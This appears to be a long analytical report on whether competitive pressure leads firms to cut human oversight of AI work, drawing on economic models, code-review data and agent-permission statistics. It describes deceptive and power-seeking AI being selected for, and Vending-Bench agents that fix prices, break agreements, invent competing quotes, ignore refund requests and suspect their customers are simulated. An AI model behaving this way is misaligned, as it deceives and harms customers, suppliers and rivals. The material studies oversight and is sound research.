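Competition selects among AI systems as well as among the firms that use them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will follow the same pattern as biological evolution and business competition. He argued that companies will have to rely more on AI to stay competitive and will copy the systems that serve them best. He expected the most successful systems to be those able to deceive people and seek power, just as a business that can steal trade secrets or mislead regulators without getting caught has an edge over one that refuses to on principle.

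People can lose control of AI systems without anyone intending it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks' argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors which happen to be harder to understand. Developers adopt the successors because they work better, and lose some control as a side effect. The paper calls such behaviour by AI systems "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, meaning that it helps a system spread while reducing people's control.

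The weak point in Hendrycks' argument is the step from "useful systems spread" to "deceptive systems spread". A company that buys an AI system doesn't want it to deceive the company or, usually, its customers, and will replace a system that it catches lying. Selection favours deception only where buyers can't detect it or don't mind it. A system has to escape detection to mislead its owner, but the owner may help it mislead a regulator. The argument is therefore more convincing for harm to outsiders than for harm to the firm. In both cases, much depends on how expensive it is to check what an AI system has done.

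### When checking costs more than firms will pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the AI economy around this expense. For each task they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge steadily lower the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on people:

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ reviewer's experience.

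A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, but checks the result only when verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. Verification costs more when errors take longer to appear. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while a venture investment can take years to turn out badly. Even if reviewing the investment takes an afternoon, the wait raises the cost because whoever approved it stays responsible throughout. Firms use AI without review for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

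The boiler company in Illustration 1 faces a small version of the same problem. It will spend at most $20 a job on review if it bears the whole loss, but at most $4 if it bears a fifth. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking also helps others, by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about what goes wrong. A firm that receives only part of this benefit will check too little, even if it passes no damage on to outsiders.

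They also find that a firm will spend less on review as its AI becomes better aligned with what people want. Suppose the boiler system improves until it passes a faulty repair once in 5,000 jobs. The expected loss falls to $4 a job, so even a company that pays for all the damage will stop buying a $5 review. This saves society a dollar a job and may be harmless in terms of accidents, but the company no longer employs anyone who looks at what the system does. If the system later changes, the company may take a while to notice.

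Review may also become more expensive as AI takes over the routine jobs that teach junior staff how to review. Senior staff correct the AI's output, and firms can use those corrections to train AI to replace them. If reviewers' experience fell to a quarter of its present level while wages stayed the same, the price of the boiler review under the formula would rise from $5 to $20, and a fully liable company would gain nothing by keeping it.

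Catalini and colleagues expect this process, if nobody counters it, to pull the economy toward what they call a Hollow Economy. Measured output soars because AI systems meet their targets, but a growing part of the work does not give people what they wanted, and people control less and less of it. They estimate the wasted part as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − share of AI work that people verify) × amount of AI work.

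Suppose AI systems do a million hours of work, people can verify 60% of it, and alignment is 0.95. Then 5% of the 400,000 unverified hours, or 20,000 hours, is wasted. If AI work grows tenfold while the verified share drops to 20%, the waste rises twentyfold to 400,000 hours, even though alignment has not changed. In the alternative, called an Augmented Economy, people expand their capacity to verify as AI use grows. They train reviewers in simulations, build tools that make AI behaviour easier to inspect, and make firms pay for the harm they cause.

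The theory gives a clear reason why oversight could shrink even if nobody is reckless, but it does not show that the Hollow Economy is likely. Catalini and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and several of their extensions on markets and liability are only sketches. The results also depend heavily on the assumption, built into the production equation, that AI labour adds to output only if people can verify it. Under that assumption, a perfectly aligned system that nobody checked would produce nothing of value. In reality, most of the boiler company's unreviewed repairs would be fine. The model is therefore a better guide to the incentive to skip review than to how much damage would result.

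### When AI-only firms replace people

A firm that keeps its human reviewers might still go out of business if firms made up entirely of AI systems can undercut it. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) examine when this would happen. They assume that each type of human worker is in limited supply, but that firms can rent unlimited copies of an AI system at a fixed price. Workers and AI systems each have some skill at particular tasks and some ability to coordinate with others. Better task skills raise a firm's output at any size, while better coordination lets it grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefits of growth.

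Under these assumptions, a group of people can outperform an AI system that beats each of them individually. In one example, six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers have the reverse scores. Because a firm needs both skills, a coder alone has an overall competence of 1.8, but a balanced team reaches 5. Firms therefore have good reason to keep people whose strengths complement each other or the AI.

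People can lose their jobs to AI in two ways. In the first, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces the people as the AI improves. Imas and colleagues give an example in which AI task skills rise from 3.0 to 3.4 while AI coordination stays just below that of the best human coordinators. The firm starts with the equivalent of 4.58 human specialists and has none by the time AI skill reaches about 3.3. In the second, people work in human-only firms that compete with AI-only firms. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only production becomes cheaper and they all lose them.

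"Sudden" here means that a small improvement in AI causes a large change in employment. The model compares industries after they have fully adjusted and does not include how long the adjustment takes, so real firms with long contracts and loyal customers could take years to close. Illustration 3 covers that delay. A loss of oversight may be harder to notice on the gradual path, because a mixed firm that replaces its last few specialists may look much the same from outside, whereas the collapse of a human-only industry will make the news.

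The model does not represent oversight or liability separately. A firm keeps a person only if her contribution to output justifies her wage, so preventing damage to outsiders would not count in a reviewer's favor. In one example, when AI becomes better than every human at the tasks but not at coordination, people who coordinate AI systems earn more than specialists. Some of these coordinators lose their jobs once AI coordinates well enough.

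Very good coordination among AI agents would also undermine the assumption that power stays divided among firms. If an AI-only firm's output grew more than in proportion to its size, one giant firm would come to supply almost all of a sufficiently large market. Present systems seem well short of that. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord which imply that doubling the number of AI agents working together raises output by about 39% to 60%, although these figures leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also say that regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI suppliers would probably prevent such extreme concentration, and that their results are not forecasts.

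### When oversight survives

The most direct remedy is to make firms pay for all the damage they cause. The boiler company then keeps its $5 review because it would otherwise lose $20. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If it has $4,000 and causes $20,000 of damage, it goes bankrupt and pays only a fifth of the damage. Compulsory insurance solves this if the insurer charges more to companies that skip review.

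Even full liability may not stop a company from cutting human review if the review causes delay. Suppose an engineer's review costs $5 a job and waiting for it loses the company another $16 in business. A fully liable company will still drop the review if it prevents less than $21 a job in expected damages. Liability also covers only harm that somebody can prove and claim for, such as a tenant's flooded flat. Nobody can sue a company for making the economy slightly harder for people to direct. If thousands of firms each do this, people can lose control even though every firm pays its damages in full.

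Customers can preserve human review by paying for it. The company that bears a fifth of the loss saves only $1 a job by dropping the engineer, so it would gain by keeping the engineer if customers paid just over $1 more for a reviewed repair. Customers will pay this only if they can tell which repairs an engineer has reviewed. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues expect trustworthy records of who did a piece of work and who approved it to command a higher price. They also expect AI companies to compete on guaranteeing results, which would favour large firms that can afford to pay when work goes wrong.

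The risk of being found out can also be a strong deterrent. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety earns nothing if customers find out, because they refuse its product. On these assumptions, a team that doubles its speed by cutting corners takes two-thirds of the market from one careful rival instead of half. A one-in-four chance of discovery cancels that gain, leaving aside the money the team saves on safety. Real customers are often more forgiving, especially if the harm falls on someone else.

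Review sometimes pays for itself by improving the work. If the engineer also notices a cheaper repair in one job out of 100, and this saves the company $200, the review is worth an extra $2 a job. Added to the $4 in avoided losses, this more than covers the $5 cost. The same applies to an editor whose changes win readers or a doctor whose questions reveal what a patient needs. This financial benefit is probably the most dependable protection for human oversight while it lasts, because it gives the firm a reason to keep the reviewer even without legal or moral pressure. But it lasts only as long as people notice things that AI misses.

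A firm with market power can pay for human review out of profits that a firm without market power wouldn't have, just as the leader of a race can give up part of its lead to improve safety. The firm may still cut oversight, since its owners may prefer a larger dividend. But its ability to keep oversight weakens the claim that competition leaves firms no choice but to cut it.

Rules that require every competitor to keep human oversight remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping it. If all boiler companies must pay for the same $5 review, none can undercut the others by skipping it, and the price of a repair rises by at most about $5. A common waiting period likewise keeps any company from gaining a speed advantage by skipping review. Both rules are harder to sustain if customers can buy from a country without them, and whether governments could still enforce them is a separate problem.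 The rules must also require an effective review, because if they require only an engineer's signature, companies will compete to find engineers who sign quickly.

Finally, AI can make human review much cheaper. Suppose a screening system costs $0.20 per repair and picks out the 2% of repairs that contain 90% of the faults. If engineers check only those, their time costs an average of $0.10 across all repairs. The company then spends $0.30 per repair to prevent $18 of expected losses. Even if it bears only a fifth of the damage, it avoids $3.60 in losses of its own. The other 98% of customers wait no longer than they would without an engineer.

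The screening system may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms could then become confident in their oversight while the real quality of the work declined. Suppose the repairs the screening system flags contain only 10% of the faults. The engineers now prevent only $2 of the $20 in expected losses. A company that bears a fifth of the damage still saves $0.40 by spending $0.30 on the review, so it will keep paying for it. The company will have engineers on the payroll and a record of their approvals, but those engineers will never see nine out of ten faulty repairs.

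## Are firms already reducing human review of AI work?

The best evidence comes from software companies, because their tools record who wrote each piece of code, who reviewed it and how long it waited. In the companies and projects that researchers studied, people wrote fewer review comments per piece of work in 2025 and 2026, and at one company they stopped looking at much of it. It is far less clear whether anyone lost control of a company as a result.

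Firms can use AI to produce more without reducing human review, and reducing review doesn't always mean that people lose control. A company that doubles its output with AI could hire enough reviewers to check all of it. Another could stop reading its code while its directors still choose the products, set the budgets and cancel projects that go wrong. The directors would remain in control at least until they needed to understand the code to make those choices.

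### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds the changes to the company's software. The company provided records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

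The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none before the order, and its review process had also changed.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any review by another person | 89% | 68% |
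| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

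People did more reviewing in total. Suppose the company used to handle 1,000 pull requests a month. Human reviewers would have commented on about 390, and 110 would have had no human reviewer. At 3,100 a month, reviewers comment on about 650, but 990 have no human reviewer. The number with human comments rises by two-thirds while the number with no human reviewer rises ninefold, so a manager who counted only completed reviews would think oversight had improved. These figures are rough because the shares and volumes may not start from exactly the same month.

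The remaining reviewers didn't seem careless with AI's work. After the order, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. So the company seems to have reduced its checks on all code, rather than on AI's code in particular.

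Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of merged changes with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The overall wait got shorter only because more changes skipped this kind of review. The company was in much the same position as the law firm in Illustration 2.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat.

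One explanation is that much of the old review caught little of importance, so dropping it was sensible. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear. The number of undone changes is a poor measure of security holes, outages or code that gradually becomes impossible to maintain. And if an AI reviewer misses the same problems as the AI author, nobody may know there is anything to undo. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

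The study by He and colleagues has other limits. Developers chose when to start using AI, so some of the extra output may have had other causes. When the study compared developers with coworkers in the same month, its main estimate was that AI raised output about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically insignificant. The company also put no limit on spending on AI tools, so large changes were more likely there than at most companies.

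The records cover only review by a second person, which is their most important limit for the question of oversight. A developer who asked AI for some code may have read every line before submitting it, and a colleague who approved it without comment may have read it too. A person may therefore have read some of the 32% of changes that had no human reviewer.

### Less comment on more code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects, whose code anyone can read, from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted.

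Most of these projects continued to have someone review each change. People reviewed around 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests a few prolific users account for it.

Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, each with at least 300 merged pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the study period. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may run older automation unrelated to modern AI.

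By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per 1,000 lines had also fallen, to 36% of its early-2024 level for code identified as AI-assisted and 46% for other code. Some of the other code was probably AI-assisted too, because many developers leave no trace of the tools they use.

Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying that by 36% or 46% gives a total number of comments between unchanged and 30% higher. This estimate is crude because it mixes a median with a pooled average, but the company that He and colleagues studied shows something similar. The median reviewer there still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of approvals without comments doubled. In both cases, people seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of attention, and with AI they had to spread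 it over more code.

This doesn't show that understanding fell by half, because AI often writes longer code for the same job, and a long but simple change may need few comments. Reviewers may also have put their questions to an AI system instead of the author. But the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", which would be hard to explain if people were keeping up with the code in some other way.

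### What people do when an agent asks permission

Besides reviewing finished code, people can supervise an agent while it works, by approving its actions or interrupting it. Most of the data on this kind of supervision comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for beginners. As they gain experience, users seem to switch from approving every step to watching for trouble.

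Long unattended runs were rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so users' trust and ambition probably contributed to it along with the models' abilities.

Businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models kept people involved most of the time. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. A Claude model made these judgements from limited context, which did not include checks that customers carried out elsewhere. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so they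 are a weak guide to how a bank or a hospital uses agents.

Even when people approved each action, their approval was often a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of permission requests, though this doesn't by itself show careless review, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the tool and replaced one routine request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because the projects weren't their own, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

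An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It was already the default for Anthropic's own staff, and in August 2026 the company made it the default on several subscription plans. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still let through 11% of dangerous commands, but he thought it better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week on Claude Code, which helps explain why they stop reading the prompts.

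So replacing a human check with an automated one can sometimes make an accident less likely. The automated check can also be added where no human was checking. A quarter of Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic says that Gusto, a business customer, adopted the automated check because its engineers were getting tired of permission requests and bypassing them. Anthropic sells the product and ran the test, so independent replication would help. The finding is plausible, though, because people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

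A person who approves 50 commands with little thought may still pay attention to the larger choices. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual commands. They kept a good deal of influence over the direction of the work, even though they gave up most of it over the individual steps. This is far from the bottom-right case in the first table, where nobody can in practice correct or stop what the firm does.

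### Approval without understanding

AI laboratories have handed over more work to AI than most companies have, partly because they mostly do research and coding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result.

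On that definition, people still have the final word on all the work that Claude leads, but the value of their approval depends on whether they understand what they approve. Anthropic found that its staff stepped in 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less correcting, or because they had become less able to tell when it needed correcting, and a count of interventions can't distinguish between these explanations.

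Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure understanding directly, with something like a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, give the people responsible little time to prepare, and ask them to explain, without help from AI, its design, its results and how it can fail. If they could not, the laboratory would have to hold back any release that depended on the work. If staff failed to understand a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. If they failed to understand only 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

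No laboratory has tried this or published any comparable measure. The researchers have a proposal to promote, and the staff they quote about losing track of their code are a few people who chose to say so. But the researchers are right that the published figures are incomplete. Even precise measures of productivity, success rates and interventions don't show whether the person who approves a change could explain it.

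People could still control a company that failed an audit. Few chief executives could explain their company's code before AI, but they controlled the company by relying on people who could. That control would start to weaken if those people could no longer explain the code either, or if executives let AI choose the projects as well as carry them out. To detect this, researchers would need to know how often managers reject an AI system's advice on prices, hiring or investment, whether they have good reasons when they accept it, and whether the firm could keep operating if it had to switch the system off. The studies here show less human review per unit of output in some kinds of work, but they measured none of these things and provide almost no evidence about control over the firm.

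### The rest of the economy is moving more slowly

Programming is unusually easy to hand to AI because a computer can test much of the result. Most businesses have handed over much less. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling up agents in any single function, such as marketing or human resources.

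Only 37% of respondents said that AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same share as the year before. The share who attributed at least 5% of their profit to AI and called its value significant was also unchanged, at 6%. About one in five said that the running costs of AI were limiting how much they used it.

If dropping oversight already gave firms a large advantage, it might show up more clearly in these profits, so flat profits suggest that the growth advantage in Illustration 3 is still small for most firms. This evidence is weak, though, because competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers. Every firm would then have to adopt AI, and none would earn more from it.

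Companies also cut fewer jobs than their managers had predicted. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% said it had, while two-thirds reported little or no change. Most firms therefore still employ the people who would review AI work, though 39% of respondents now expect cuts in the coming year.

The few respondents whose organisations profit most from AI were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling up agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to say that their organisation had set rules for how and when a person must check a model's output. This is some evidence against the gradual accounts, because on the simplest version of the competitive argument, the heaviest and most successful users of AI should be the ones abandoning such rules.

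I would not put much weight on this evidence yet, because the group has only 92 members and a rule about when people must check AI work can also exempt most of it. Profitable companies may also have more money to spend on careful management.

 McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents were describing their own organisations.

### Does competition cause the decline in review?

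The company that He and colleagues studied reduced human review after an order from its chief technology officer. The researchers had no data on its rivals, and a monopolist with the same target might have done the same. Their study shows what happens when output grows beyond what reviewers can check, whatever the reason for the growth.

An experiment could separate the two causes by exposing some teams to more competition than others and recording how much work they hand to AI and how carefully they check the results. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment. Participants in the race experiment described in the previous section had no AI to supervise.

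Most studies of delegation don't address whether firms are reducing human review of AI work. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which let people hand over decisions in a structured way. Its own experiment compares delegating to an AI system during a negotiation with getting advice or coaching from it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) examines whether people delegate more to AI teammates than to human ones, which they might do because handing work to a machine doesn't strain a relationship.

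*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes the closest study design, but it is still only a proposal. Participants would watch short lessons and answer questions about them, and some groups would get more questions than they could answer without the AI in the time allowed. The researchers would record each time control passed between the person and the AI. The results would be useful because deadlines are one way competition affects employees, but the study would not reproduce the risk of losing customers to a competitor that checks less.

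The laboratories provide some evidence that competitors will accept limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that competition can push companies towards safety as well as away from it. But evaluators can watch the work without delaying it, so admitting them slows a laboratory much less than human review of every change would. Anthropic has also asked governments to make such access compulsory, as a company might if it worried about bearing the burden alone.

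Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and others to require laboratories to wait before using a new model in their own research. This rule would be a harder test, because a laboratory that observed the delay while its rivals ignored it would lose some of the speed that the model was supposed to provide.

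## What do AI agents do when they run businesses and trade with each other?

In the software companies described so far, AI writes much of the code, but people still decide what to sell and at what price. In a few experiments, AI makes those decisions too. These experiments come closest to showing how AI-run firms would treat their customers and each other, though they are small and several were run by companies that sell or test AI.

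### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Staff from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler without telling the model.

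The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. It agreed to stop offering discounts but resumed within days. It also sold tungsten cubes at a loss, briefly claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

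The December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" to impose discipline. Weekly losses became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. The chief executive probably contributed little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. A checklist helped more, because it made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

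The business still needed people to step in. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Employees also talked the shopkeeper agent into announcing that one of them had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to take the post back. Anthropic never gave the agent access to a payment system, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything.

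Anthropic could overrule this agent at any time, and to a large extent so could its customers. The agent failed through incompetence, and a company relying on one like it would go bankrupt or hire a manager long before people lost control of it.

### A shop with a lease

Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month. They gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, and put it in charge of two human employees.

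About five months after the opening in April 2026, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, which is unclear, it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 fall, and a human manager in the same premises might have lost nearly as much.

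In August, Luna decided to fire an employee who had arrived late, left their post and charged snacks to the shop's card. Barmann (2026) reported the decision in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, and complained that the shop seemed to exist mainly to promote Andon Labs. Luna has less power over people than the firing suggests, because Andon Labs is the legal employer. Its human team also handles personnel matters, such as pay for a shift that Luna cancels, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

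The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions, which could mean anything from careful approval to the habitual clicking that Anthropic found among its coding customers. Shop staff clearly have some discretion. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a "decent manager" because it is flexible about time off.

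Lukas Petersson, one of the founders of Andon Labs, is more impressed. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's vending machine had become so successful that it was a bit boring, and that he doubted people could do much better. Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, giving an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full operational authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared only about two weeks into the experiment, when an AI-run café could attract plenty of people who would never come back.

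### A year of simulated competition

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where it can compare many businesses under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the main version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

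The agents start with $500. Futurism reported an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best agent made less than a fifth of that. Petersson's remark that people couldn't do much better may hold for one office refrigerator, but his own company's estimate suggests that they could do much better in the simulated business.

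In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents sell at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money. Each is told that its rivals are AI systems but not which models they are. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

In one deal from this contest, all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and said that everyone would then sell out at a profit within a couple of days. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers wanted 300 bottles and always chose the cheapest, splitting the sales equally at $2.15 would earn each seller $65. Undercutting the others at $2.14 would earn GPT-5.6 Sol $192 and leave them with nothing,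 while saving customers one cent per bottle.

Opus 5 broke such agreements 11 times across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails carried no clear penalty.

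An earlier Anthropic model behaved in much the same way. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. It called the practice unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It also planned to become a rival's wholesaler so it could dictate the rival's prices. In separate simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

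If dishonest agents reliably earned more, market selection would spread them, as Hendrycks feared, but the results are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 seemed free of its predecessors' deceptive tactics but also earned less than they had. Yet both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which refused every invitation to collude in those five runs, finished ahead of Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over the six July runs and still won. The refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so treating customers decently cost little in this market.

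Andon Labs told the agents to make more money than their rivals, and a false quote that persuades a supplier to lower its price helps them do that, so none of this behavior shows an agent defying its owner. The victims were customers, suppliers and competitors. A real owner might object because of the legal risk, or might be pleased and ask no questions.

Nobody tried to correct the agents, so the tests can't show whether they would have accepted correction. The agents could report problems to management, but every report in the July round got the same automatic reply that management might or might not act on it. A better test would have an owner order the agent, halfway through the year, to leave a profitable cartel, and then check whether it did. Fable 5 also sometimes reasoned that its customers were only part of a simulation, so its conduct may not show how it would treat people it believed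 were real.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

The vending agents fixed prices by email, which leaves evidence for a court. Economists worry more about sellers that keep prices high without communicating, because competition law in most countries targets agreements. The best-known experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), used simple learning programs that predate today's language models.

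Two sellers, A and B, offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and both set a new price every round. The share of potential customers who buy from A is

e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) + e^((2 − B's price)/0.25) + 1].

The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A lower price wins customers from seller B, but some stay because they like B's product better. With 1,000 potential customers, the formula gives the following results.

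| Prices | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $222 | $222 | 943 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 | 734 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $410 | $202 | 841 |

If the sellers met only once, they would end up at about $1.47, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their joint profit is highest at about $1.92. At that price, either can earn more for one round, $410, by undercutting the other. But if A undercuts B, and B responds by dropping to $1.47 in the next round, A has to match it and earns $410 and then $222, a total of $632. A would have earned $674 over the two rounds by keeping its price at $1.92.

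The programs had to learn this by trial and error. For every pair of prices in the previous round, each program stored estimates of how much long-run profit each possible next price would bring. The programs chose prices mostly at random at first and gradually experimented less, updating their estimates as they saw their profits. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices that gave them 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. In the table's terms, each would earn roughly $303 to $326.

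Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few rounds both returned to their earlier prices. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. With more sellers, the extra profit shrank but did not disappear, falling from 85% of the maximum with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

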